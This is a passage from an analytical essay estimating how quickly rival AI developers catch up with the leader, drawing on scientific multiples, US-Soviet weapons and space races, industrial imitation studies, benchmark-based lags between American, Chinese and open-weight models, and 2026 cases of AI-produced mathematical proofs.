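$$E[T]=\frac{1-e^{-m_0a}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0a}\left(\frac{1-e^{-m_1b}}{m_1}+\frac{e^{-m_1b}}{m_2}\right).$$

In an invented example, a follower's rate of discovery is 0.1 a year at first, rises to 0.3 when news of the leader's success arrives at six months, and rises to 1 when the leader's methods leak at eighteen months. The average lag is 2.0 years. About 5% of followers succeed independently, 25% after hearing the news but before the leak, and 70% by copying the leaked methods. If the leader could hide its methods forever but not its success, the average lag would be 3.7 years. If it could hide both, the average would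 be ten years.

A historian who collected only the independent arrivals from many such races would find an average gap of three months, because anyone slower than six months would have heard the news. That is far shorter than the actual lag of two years or the ten years a follower would have needed alone. Scientific multiples are therefore a poor source for the lag between AI developers, which ends when the follower first arrives, whether independently or after hearing the news.

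News can speed followers up, but it can also make them change direction, as it did for many of the structural biologists whose rivals published first. The example includes only the first effect.

### Races between the superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided part of this problem in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014) by studying races in which the follower could succeed by any route. He listed six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted, and estimated how many months separated the two countries on each. The table gives five of these races, with the dates that best match his figures.

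| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's gap | Gap by another definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 16 July 1945 | USSR, 29 August 1949 | 49 months | 74 months, to a bomb of Soviet design |
| Hydrogen bomb | US, 1 November 1952 | USSR, 22 November 1955 | 36 months | 9 months, to the first Soviet bomb with some fusion |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 4 October 1957 | US, 31 January 1958 | 4 months | Same |
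| Human spaceflight | USSR, 12 April 1961 | US, 5 May 1961 | 1 month | 10 months, to the first American in orbit |
| Long-range missile | US, September 1959 | USSR, January 1960 | 4 months | 15 months by full-range test flight, with the USSR first |

The sixth race was to build missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target. Bostrom put the Soviet Union 60 months behind. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies.

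The dates are reliable, but several of the gaps depend on how the event is defined. For the hydrogen bomb, Bostrom's table gives 1953 as the Soviet year, but his 36-month gap runs to 1955. He explains in a note that the 1953 bomb involved fusion reactions, but the 1955 bomb was the first Soviet one to get most of its power from them. The American device of 1952 was the size of a building, and no aircraft could carry it. If the event is dropping a full hydrogen bomb from an aircraft, the Soviet Union was first by six months.

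Which country led in missiles also depends on the measure. The Soviet R-7 flew about 6,000 kilometers in August 1957, and the American Atlas first flew its full range in November 1958, but Bostrom counted deployed missiles, which put the United States ahead. In human spaceflight, Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, while Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute flight that year did not reach orbit. John Glenn orbited in February 1962.

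The median of Bostrom's six gaps is 20 months, or about a year with the alternative definitions in the table. But with only six cases, the median is very unstable. Leaving out the multiple-warhead missiles would cut it from 20 months to four.

The median gap depends even more on which races are included. The United States landed people on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union tried to follow, but gave up after all four of the giant rockets it launched for its Moon program failed. More than 57 years after the American landing, no other country has landed people there. Adding that race raises the median from 20 months to three years. All six of Bostrom's races had a second finisher, so they cannot show how often the follower drops out.

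These gaps also cover only the two countries that were trying hardest. By the dates in Bostrom's table, the third country followed the first by seven years for the fission bomb, five for the hydrogen bomb, eight for satellites and 42 for human spaceflight. Britain acquired long-range missiles nine years after the United States, by buying American ones. The median for these five technologies is eight years. Most of the third countries' extra delay probably reflects their willingness to pay, since rockets were no secret by 2003, when China launched its first astronaut.

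Some lags are also too short to be the time it takes to follow a rival. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, which is too little time to build a launcher from nothing. It had been developing rockets for years and had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite, so the lag reflects how close it already was when Sputnik went up.

### The Soviet fission bomb

The Soviet fission bomb is the best-documented race of the six, and the one in which the follower had the most help. The lag can be split into a late start and slower work. If the leader starts at $s_1$ and takes a time $d_1$, and the follower starts at $s_2$ and takes $d_2$, then

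$$\text{lag}=(s_2-s_1)+(d_2-d_1).$$

The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the American effort to build an atomic bomb took three and a half years, which would mean it began in January 1942. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the Soviet test came four years and nine days after Stalin ordered a full-scale project, so he signed the order on 20 August 1945. By these dates, the Soviet Union started 43 months later and took six months longer, so its late start explains almost all of the lag.

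Soviet physicists had begun work on a small scale during the war. If the project is dated from early 1943, when Igor Kurchatov took charge of the research, the Soviet Union started only about a year after the United States and took three years longer to finish. The later starting date seems closer to the truth, because the wartime project had few people and very little uranium, but the real answer lies between the two.

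Knowing that a bomb worked seems to have led Stalin to speed up the Soviet project in 1945. Drawing on the historian David Holloway's research, Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports that Stalin and his closest colleagues were well informed about the American project by then, but felt no urgency to speed up their own, even when the first American test was imminent. Spies had told Stalin that the Americans were building a bomb, but he did not sign the order committing the country's resources until two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the American success was public.

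Espionage helped Soviet physicists with the research itself. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he passed it on by suggesting promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves. The device they exploded in 1949 was still a copy, identical to the Nagasaki bomb.

How much time this saved is disputed. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians had for decades linked the speed of the Soviet success to three spies inside the American project. Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes have since identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer, but when the article appeared they were still waiting for files that would show exactly what he worked on. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* cites unnamed historians' estimate that espionage saved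 one to two years. By that estimate, the lag without espionage would have been about five or six years instead of four.

Gordin, by contrast, writes that the physics was not especially hard, and that the shortage of uranium, the ruined heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet project most. The United States and its allies had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. Stalin overcame these obstacles by forcing the economy to serve the project, seizing industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe, and searching Central Asia for ore.

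Which view is right depends on which part of the project finished last. A stolen bomb design saves no time if the plutonium isn't ready. The Soviet project overran its target of two and a half years by eighteen months, and Weapons and Warfare attributes the overrun to problems with the plutonium reactor. This favors Gordin's view, but stolen information about how to produce plutonium could have saved time on the slowest part too.

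The next Soviet test gives a rough check on the estimate of up to two years saved. On 24 September 1951, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of its own design, with a yield of 38 kilotons against 22 for the copy. It came 25 months after the copy, which fits the estimate. But the designers had learned from building the copy, and they might have finished their own bomb sooner if they had not been told to copy first. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Russia has declassified a lot of material on these years since he wrote his history of the project, so better estimates may be possible.

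American forecasters mostly expected a longer lag. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, told Congress in October 1945 that it would take the Soviets 5 to 20 years. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years, which would have meant 1951. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

Gordin explains why Groves forecast less accurately than people who knew less. Groves was right about the uranium and the industry, but he assumed normal circumstances and seems to have ignored the spies. Forecasters also meant different things by having a bomb, from knowing how to make one to holding a stockpile, and "five years" could start in 1945 or whenever someone asked.

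Despite help of every kind, the Soviet project was no faster than the American one. Gordin notes that no country since has built a bomb faster than the United States did. A follower may still have to build the factories even if it can avoid the first country's mistakes.

### How soon competitors follow in industry

Companies get most of their useful information about rivals legally. Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon information reached their rivals (*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, 1985). On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year of its development.

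The first figure means that many rivals hear of a product before it exists. If development takes three years, a rival learns of the decision to develop the product when the work is at most half done, and can start its own version before the leader has succeeded. The second figure is closer to the disclosure delay for methods, which is $a+b$ in the formula above. Neither figure is a lag, because neither includes the time the rival needs to make its own version. Both are also firms' estimates about their own industries rather than dates from records.

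Some of this information travels through conversation. Von Hippel explains in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that engineers need know-how too specialized for anyone to publish, so they must develop it themselves or ask someone who has it. The people most likely to have it are often engineers at competing firms.

Published work seems to spread more slowly. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* puts the most common delay before one firm cites another's work at 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These delays include the time the citing firm took to do and publish its own work, so they are a poor measure of when its staff first learned of the idea.

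*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) contains the best-known figures for the delay until a rival product is on sale. Agarwal and Gort measured the time from the first commercial sale of 46 major new products until competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced in 1967–86. They concluded that knowledge and skills had come to move more easily between firms, which reduced the first company's cost advantage, and that growing markets had also shortened the delay.

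The fall is too large to dismiss, but the final figure is uncertain. Agarwal and Gort took their dates from an annual trade directory, so each could be wrong by most of a year. The sample contains only products that looked important in hindsight, and the most recent average may be based on as few as five products. Censoring could also have lowered that average, since a product introduced in 1980 could show a delay of at most six years by the end of the study.

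In *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, Poletti, Engelland and Ling tried to fix these weaknesses. They read every new-product announcement in the Wall Street Journal from 1985 to 2004, kept 630 products that all three considered new to the world, and searched for the first announcement of an imitation. They found one for 423 products, after an average delay of 321 days. The average fell from 377 days at the start of the period to 171 in 2004.

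They also concluded that delays were shrinking at the same rate as in Agarwal and Gort's data, 0.031 a year against 0.0293, but these numbers appear to be in different units. A fall of 0.0293 years per year adds up to only three years in a century, so Agarwal and Gort's figure must be a proportion, about 3% a year. The newer figure is a fall of 0.031 years, or 11 days, each year, which is about 4% of the delay.

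No imitation in the data came more than 625 days after the original, and 207 products had no imitations. This is strange, because one would expect at least a few imitators to take three or four years. Perhaps the search missed late imitators, or counted them as something new. The study also left out drugs and cars, and many of the products it included were foods, soaps and cosmetics, which are much easier to imitate than an AI system.

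Poletti and colleagues discuss software as one example. VisiCalc, the first user-friendly spreadsheet program, went on sale in May 1979, and its first competitor, SuperCalc, followed nine months later. SuperCalc was the better product but did not displace VisiCalc. Lotus 1-2-3, which combined a spreadsheet with graphics and a database, came out 44 months after VisiCalc and soon outsold it. A rival therefore took at most nine months to match VisiCalc's capability, but VisiCalc led the market for almost four years.

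### Criteria for a comparison group

Someone choosing past cases to compare with AI developers should apply the following tests before looking at how long the gaps were.

1. The cases should allow the same kinds of arrival. If AI followers can hire the leader's staff or study its products, cases that exclude copying will answer a different question.
2. The gap should end with the same event. For AI, this is usually a follower having a capability that matches one the leader had on a stated date, not a follower selling a product or overtaking the leader.
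3. A similar number of rivals should have been able to pay for an attempt, and already have been trying when the leader succeeded.
4. Followers should have needed similar things. Uranium, factories and chips are harder to get quickly than a recipe, and a law or a patent can block a follower that knows exactly what to do.
5. The sample should include leaders that nobody followed, with the time each stayed alone.
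6. The cases should be recent enough for news to have traveled at something like today's speed. Europeans took about a thousand years to master Chinese porcelain, but that has no bearing on companies in the same city.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the group.

| Comparison group | What ends the gap | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ogburn and Thomas, all 129 cases | Independent discovery | 3 years (median) |
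| Ogburn and Thomas, first made in 1850–1900 | Independent discovery | Same calendar year (median) |
| Bostrom's six races | Second country succeeds, by any route | 20 months (median) |
| Bostrom's six and the Moon landing | Second country succeeds, by any route | 3 years (median) |
| Five of Bostrom's races | Third country succeeds, by any route | 8 years (median) |
| Mansfield, 100 firms | Rivals know how the product works | About 1 year (average) |
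| Agarwal and Gort, 1967–86 | Competitors enter the market | 3.4 years (mean) |
| Poletti and colleagues, 1985–2004 | First imitation announced | 321 days (mean, imitated products only) |

No group passes every test. The superpower races most resemble AI development in cost, the small number of contenders and how closely rivals watched each other, but most of them required new heavy industry. The product studies are the closest match on hiring and legal copying, but most of the products cost far less to develop than a leading AI system. To estimate the lag between the two leading AI developers, it makes sense to use both groups and treat the range between them, from under a year to about three and a half years, as real uncertainty.

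Ogburn and Thomas's list suits the narrower question of how long followers would need if a leader could hide even the fact that it had succeeded. The list probably underestimates that time, because truncation removed the long gaps. The third-country figures are a better starting point for estimating when a capability will spread beyond the two leaders. Those lags are several times longer than the gaps between the superpowers and depend heavily on who chooses to fund the work.

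## Lags already measured between AI developers

The record of lags between rival AI developers meets most of the criteria for a good comparison group, though it covers only a few years and a few firms. But an AI system has many abilities, and a rival may match some in weeks and others in a year, so every measured lag depends on how the researcher defines catching up.

### What counts as catching up

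The simplest way to measure a lag is to compare the dates on which two developers' models reached the same score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. This works only while the benchmark is hard. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. On 30 advanced high school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Scores this close to the maximum can't show who is ahead, let alone by how long. On a harder software benchmark, the three models scored 41.7%, 60.7% and 78.0%.

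CAISI keeps that software benchmark private because developers can train their models toward public tests. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, points to evidence that this distorts comparisons between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models do worse relative to closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones. Public tests alone would then understate how far open-weight models lag.

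A combined index avoids relying on one benchmark. CAISI uses item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task from the pattern of successes and failures. In its simplest form, the chance $p$ that a model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=10^{(\theta-b)/400}.$$

An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model that solved half of a set of tasks would then solve 91%. The Epoch Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. An index remains useful after individual benchmarks become too easy, but it hides differences between skills.

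A researcher with an index can also measure the lag in two directions. The backward-looking lag is how old the leader's position was when the follower reached it. The forward-looking lag is how long one of the leader's models stayed unmatched. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. No closed model had scored that high before Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, so the backward-looking lag was five months. But Kimi K2.6 was also the first open-weight model in Epoch's data to reach GPT-5's score, 256 days after GPT-5's release, so the forward-looking lag was more than eight months.

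These figures differ because developers improve their public models in jumps. The leading score barely moved for three months after GPT-5, and the backward-looking lag for a follower that reached it anywhere in that range includes the whole wait. Forward-looking lags have a different weakness. The newest models have not been matched yet, and leaving them out would drop long lags from the data.

Another approach is to compare when each developer first used a named technique, such as a new training method, in a model. The dates are usually clear, but the follower's version may be much weaker. A named result, such as the proof of a particular theorem, is easier to judge because each developer either has a proof or doesn't. The date still depends on whether a developer tried to prove it, and one theorem reveals little about what else a system can do.

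The estimated lag for GLM-5.2 depends heavily on the measure used. Z.ai placed it between two Anthropic models on coding. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. CAISI put it level with older models.

| Who judged, and on what | Model that GLM-5.2 matched | Release of that model | Lag |
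|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Claude Opus 4.7 or slightly better | 16 April 2026 | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis, overall | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |

The developer's own figure is the shortest, as one would expect. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on its private software benchmark, so Z.ai's claim about coding probably depends on the coding tests it chose.

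### The time between success and release

All of these measures use release dates, but a developer may have a working model for months before anyone outside can test it. If the leader succeeds internally at $i_1$ and releases at $r_1$, and the follower does so at $i_2$ and $r_2$, then

$$r_2-r_1=(i_2-i_1)+(h_2-h_1),$$

where $h=r-i$ is the time each keeps its model private. The lag between releases equals the lag between working models only if both wait equally long. If the leader waits longer, the public lag is too short.

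OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. About a year after that release, Anthropic took the top place on Epoch's index from OpenAI. If Anthropic had held its model for two months before release, the lag between finished models was about seventeen months, compared with about twelve between releases.

In an older case, the lag depends on whether the follower's model is dated by training or by publication. Ben Cottier's 2022 study of the models that followed GPT-3, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, includes DeepMind's Gopher. DeepMind had trained Gopher by December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, but published nothing about it for another year, so the lag by publication is more than eighteen months. The first comparable model available to download was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

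Developers sometimes announce a result before they release the model. OpenAI showed test results for its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. xAI released Grok 4, which scored about the same on Epoch's index, on 9 July 2025, 84 days after o3's release but 201 days after its announcement. The longer figure is closer to how long OpenAI had the capability before xAI showed it, although OpenAI changed o3 somewhat before releasing it.

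Epoch AI also warns that leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A withheld model has no release date, so the public record omits it. Public lags therefore leave out the time a leader has a capability before releasing it, and anyone estimating how long a leader could keep a capability secret would need to add an estimate of that time.

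### Between the leading American companies

GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure measures how long individual models stay in the lead, not the lag between companies. OpenAI ends its own model's lead whenever it releases a better one. A company that frequently releases small improvements will also have shorter leads per model than one that saves them up, even if its rivals are no closer. The Decoder notes that recent jumps have been smaller and more frequent.

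Epoch AI's published scores and dates allow a more direct calculation. For each of nine record-setting releases, the next table gives the time until another American company released a model that scored at least as high. It uses the May 2026 scores, except the March 2025 score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from Epoch AI's data on the leading models.

| Leading release | Date | First rival company to match it | Lag |
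|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 17 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 16 days |
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | xAI, Grok 4 | 84 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 days |
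| OpenAI GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 days |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | 14 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None listed by 28 May 2026 | More than 84 days |

The median is 56 days. The individual lags are much less certain, because many of the matches are within the margin of error. Grok 4 beat o3 by 0.2 points, though each score is uncertain by several points. GPT-5.2 is 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in the May 2026 scores, but two points behind it in the earlier version of the index that Epoch AI used to compare American and Chinese models. By the earlier scores, no other developer matched Gemini 3 Pro until February 2026, which makes the lag 79 days instead of 23.

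The two-month lag is only for the quickest rival. Google matched GPT-5's score after 103 days, Anthropic after 182 and Meta after 244. Anthropic had come within 0.1 points after 109 days, so its lag could easily be much shorter. Meta was the fourth company to reach that level, less than two weeks before the first open-weight model.

### Between American and Chinese developers

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

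Estimates for 2026 cover much the same range, and people with different interests prefer different ends of it. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI judged the model level with GPT-5 from August 2025, while DeepSeek compared it with three models from November and December. Both calculations are sound, so the dispute is about which American model DeepSeek V4 equaled.

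Estimates of the trend also differ. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI sees a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance difference had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record. That figure doesn't tell us the lag in time, because 3% could be a few weeks of progress on a benchmark where scores are rising fast, or a year on one where they have nearly stopped.

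Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, is the main evidence for a much shorter lag. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests, though American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports more mixed results. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

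Fable 5 had come out in June, so Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on that index was at most about six weeks. A month earlier, GLM-5.2 had been more than three months behind. One strong release can cut this lag by more than half, but the lag then grows every day until the next one, so it would be a mistake to treat the July figure as typical. Kimi K3 also did much worse on some skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes its weakness at exploiting software flaws.

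The most recent warning, however, is that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (Ahmed, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, 27 November 2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, so it counts as copying rather than independent discovery. It could matter a great deal to companies that can't afford to rediscover everything themselves. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

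The 2026 measurements suggest that a Chinese developer takes about four to eight months to match a given American model on broad tests. The lag could be shorter, given Kimi K3, or longer, given CAISI's private benchmarks.

### Between closed and open-weight models

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models partly reflects the lag of Chinese developers. The open-weight lag also matters separately because once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can have its capabilities, and the developer can't withdraw them.

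Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. A model counted as significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in fewer than 5% of the refits. The average lag was four months.

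A model that wins 5% of the time is probably still behind, so this test is generous. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals about seven months, with an interval of six to nine. The same data give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method.

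Lags on particular skills tend to be longer. The table adds the estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and those from Britain's AI Security Institute, which Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August.

| Measured by | Skill | Period or date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
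| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | Cyber | Start of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AI Security Institute, in Semafor | Cyber | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Assembling furniture from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general lag may have grown by a month, and the cyber lag may have shrunk by two or three months. Both changes are small compared with the differences between methods, so neither is good evidence of a trend. For a specific dangerous skill, six or seven months is a safer estimate than the four-month average, which depends on a lenient test and on public benchmarks.

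### From o1-preview to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known outside the field, released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. People often cite this interval as the time it takes to copy a breakthrough.

But DeepSeek had put an earlier reasoning model, a preview called R1-Lite, online on 20 November 2024. The interval also measures only how long DeepSeek took to have the technique, and is weak evidence of how long it took to have the same ability.

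| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released | DeepSeek's first public reasoning model | 69 days |
| o1-preview released | R1 released | 130 days |
| Full o1 released, 17 December 2024 | R1 matches it, by DeepSeek's own tests | 34 days |
| Full o1 released, 17 December 2024 | A Chinese model clearly passes it on Epoch's index | 220 days |

DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as the full o1 on mathematics and coding. On Epoch's index, R1 scored 139.3, between o1-mini's 136.6 and o1's 142.7. An updated R1 was practically level with o1 in May 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 clearly passed o1 in July. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

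OpenAI also had the technique before it released o1 in September 2024. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI staff were excited about an internal project called Q*, which could solve some school mathematics problems. If Q* was an early form of the same work, OpenAI was at least fourteen months ahead of R1. But a model that solves school problems is far from o1, so this is an upper range for the lag and a poor estimate of it.

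DeepSeek can't have been a strictly independent discoverer, since it knew about o1. OpenAI had also disclosed the general approach when it announced that it had trained o1 to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. But OpenAI did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users to make copying harder.

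DeepSeek did publish its method. Starting from its own general model, V3, it had the model write a group of answers to each mathematics or coding problem, and a program checked which were right. If the answers in a group earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, training makes answer $i$ more or less likely according to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

The training formula makes an answer more likely if it scores higher than the others in its group. On one competition mathematics test, training with this formula alone raised the share of correct answers from about 16% to 71%. DeepSeek had described the formula in a February 2024 paper on training models to do mathematics, seven months before o1-preview, so it was working along these lines before it could have known that OpenAI had succeeded.

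OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning produced by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3 contained answers written by those models. V3's training data could have included such answers without including o1's reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden. Other researchers have reproduced the effect of DeepSeek's published training method, so DeepSeek did not need a secret copy of o1 to achieve it.

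DeepSeek is best classified as an informed arrival with disputed copying, and it had a head start. Its 130 days are therefore a poor estimate of how long a typical follower needs after hearing the news. A developer with no earlier work on reinforcement learning, or no strong general model to start from, would have taken longer. The news may also have saved DeepSeek less time than the short interval suggests, because DeepSeek was already close.

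### Gold medals two days apart

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Its score of 35 points out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. OpenAI had former medalists mark its answers, whereas Google DeepMind waited for the contest's coordinators to mark its answers.

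The contestants sat the exam on 15 and 16 July, so neither company could have earned a medal on these problems earlier, however good its model was. Both also wanted to announce while people were paying attention. The two-day gap reflects the timing of the marking and publicity.

The previous contest gives a wider limit on the real gap. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in July 2024, one short of gold, so it probably reached gold standard at some time in the following year. OpenAI probably did too, since it announced no medal in 2024. If two developers reach a standard $g$ years apart, with $g$ less than one, and the timing of an annual exam is random relative to their progress, the chance that no exam falls between them is

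$$P(\text{tie})=1-g.$$

On an annual exam, developers three months apart would tie 75% of the time, and developers six months apart would tie half the time. The 1922 list of multiples similarly gave dates in whole years, which turned gaps of several months into ties. Problems from earlier contests could give a finer measure, but their solutions may have been in the models' training data.

### Two proofs on the same day

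The same thing happened without an exam sixteen months later, on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, had been open since the late 1970s. It means that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a sum over the entries of a square table of numbers, although a very similar sum, the determinant, is easy to compute. Both companies provided versions of their proofs that a computer can check line by line.

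OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs less than a day apart. This is much stronger evidence of closeness than the olympiad tie, because nothing about the problem fixed the date. OpenAI very probably had all or most of its proof before Anthropic published, since it would have had little time to find and formally check one afterwards.

The release dates don't set a minimum on how long either company had held its proof. Suppose one company finishes in September and spends two months checking and writing up, and another finishes in late November. If the second hears that the first is about to publish, it has a strong reason to rush out its own proof the same day, much as Correns hurried to finish his paper in 1900. The releases would then be a few hours apart, even though the results were two months apart.

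Two companies can also tie because one learned of the other's plans. A company that hears which problem a rival is working on knows that someone competent thinks it is within reach, and can put its own models on it. It could hear this through staff who change jobs, shared collaborators or rumors. The proofs would then come close together for the same reason as the mobile phone engineers' inventions. Telling these explanations apart would require dated internal logs showing when each company started, when its model found the proof, and when its staff first heard of the other's work.

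### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by them can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

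On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that blowup can happen without an outside force. Alpöge works at Anthropic, and the two relied heavily on AI. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed their work in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The two publications are 73 days apart.

Whether 73 days is a gap depends first on how the discovery is defined. If it is blowup under some smooth force, both proofs qualify in the same setting, because a force of zero is also smooth. If it is blowup without a force, OpenAI's September proof does not count, so Buckmaster and Alpöge would be the first discoverers and there would be no second date to compare. The version without a force is closer to what many mathematicians wanted to know, but the prize problem's official wording allows a force in a proof of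 blowup.

The definition does not settle who depended on whom. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before its announcement, so his prompts had passed through the company's systems. If he is right, OpenAI at least knew about their work before it produced its proof, and may have copied part of it.

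OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report both positions. Experts had discussed possible routes to blowup for years, so two teams could have chosen similar methods without any leak. OpenAI's denial does not rule out that someone there heard the approach looked promising without seeing any mathematics. For a system that needs only 88 hours once started, a hint about where to look could be worth more than months of research.

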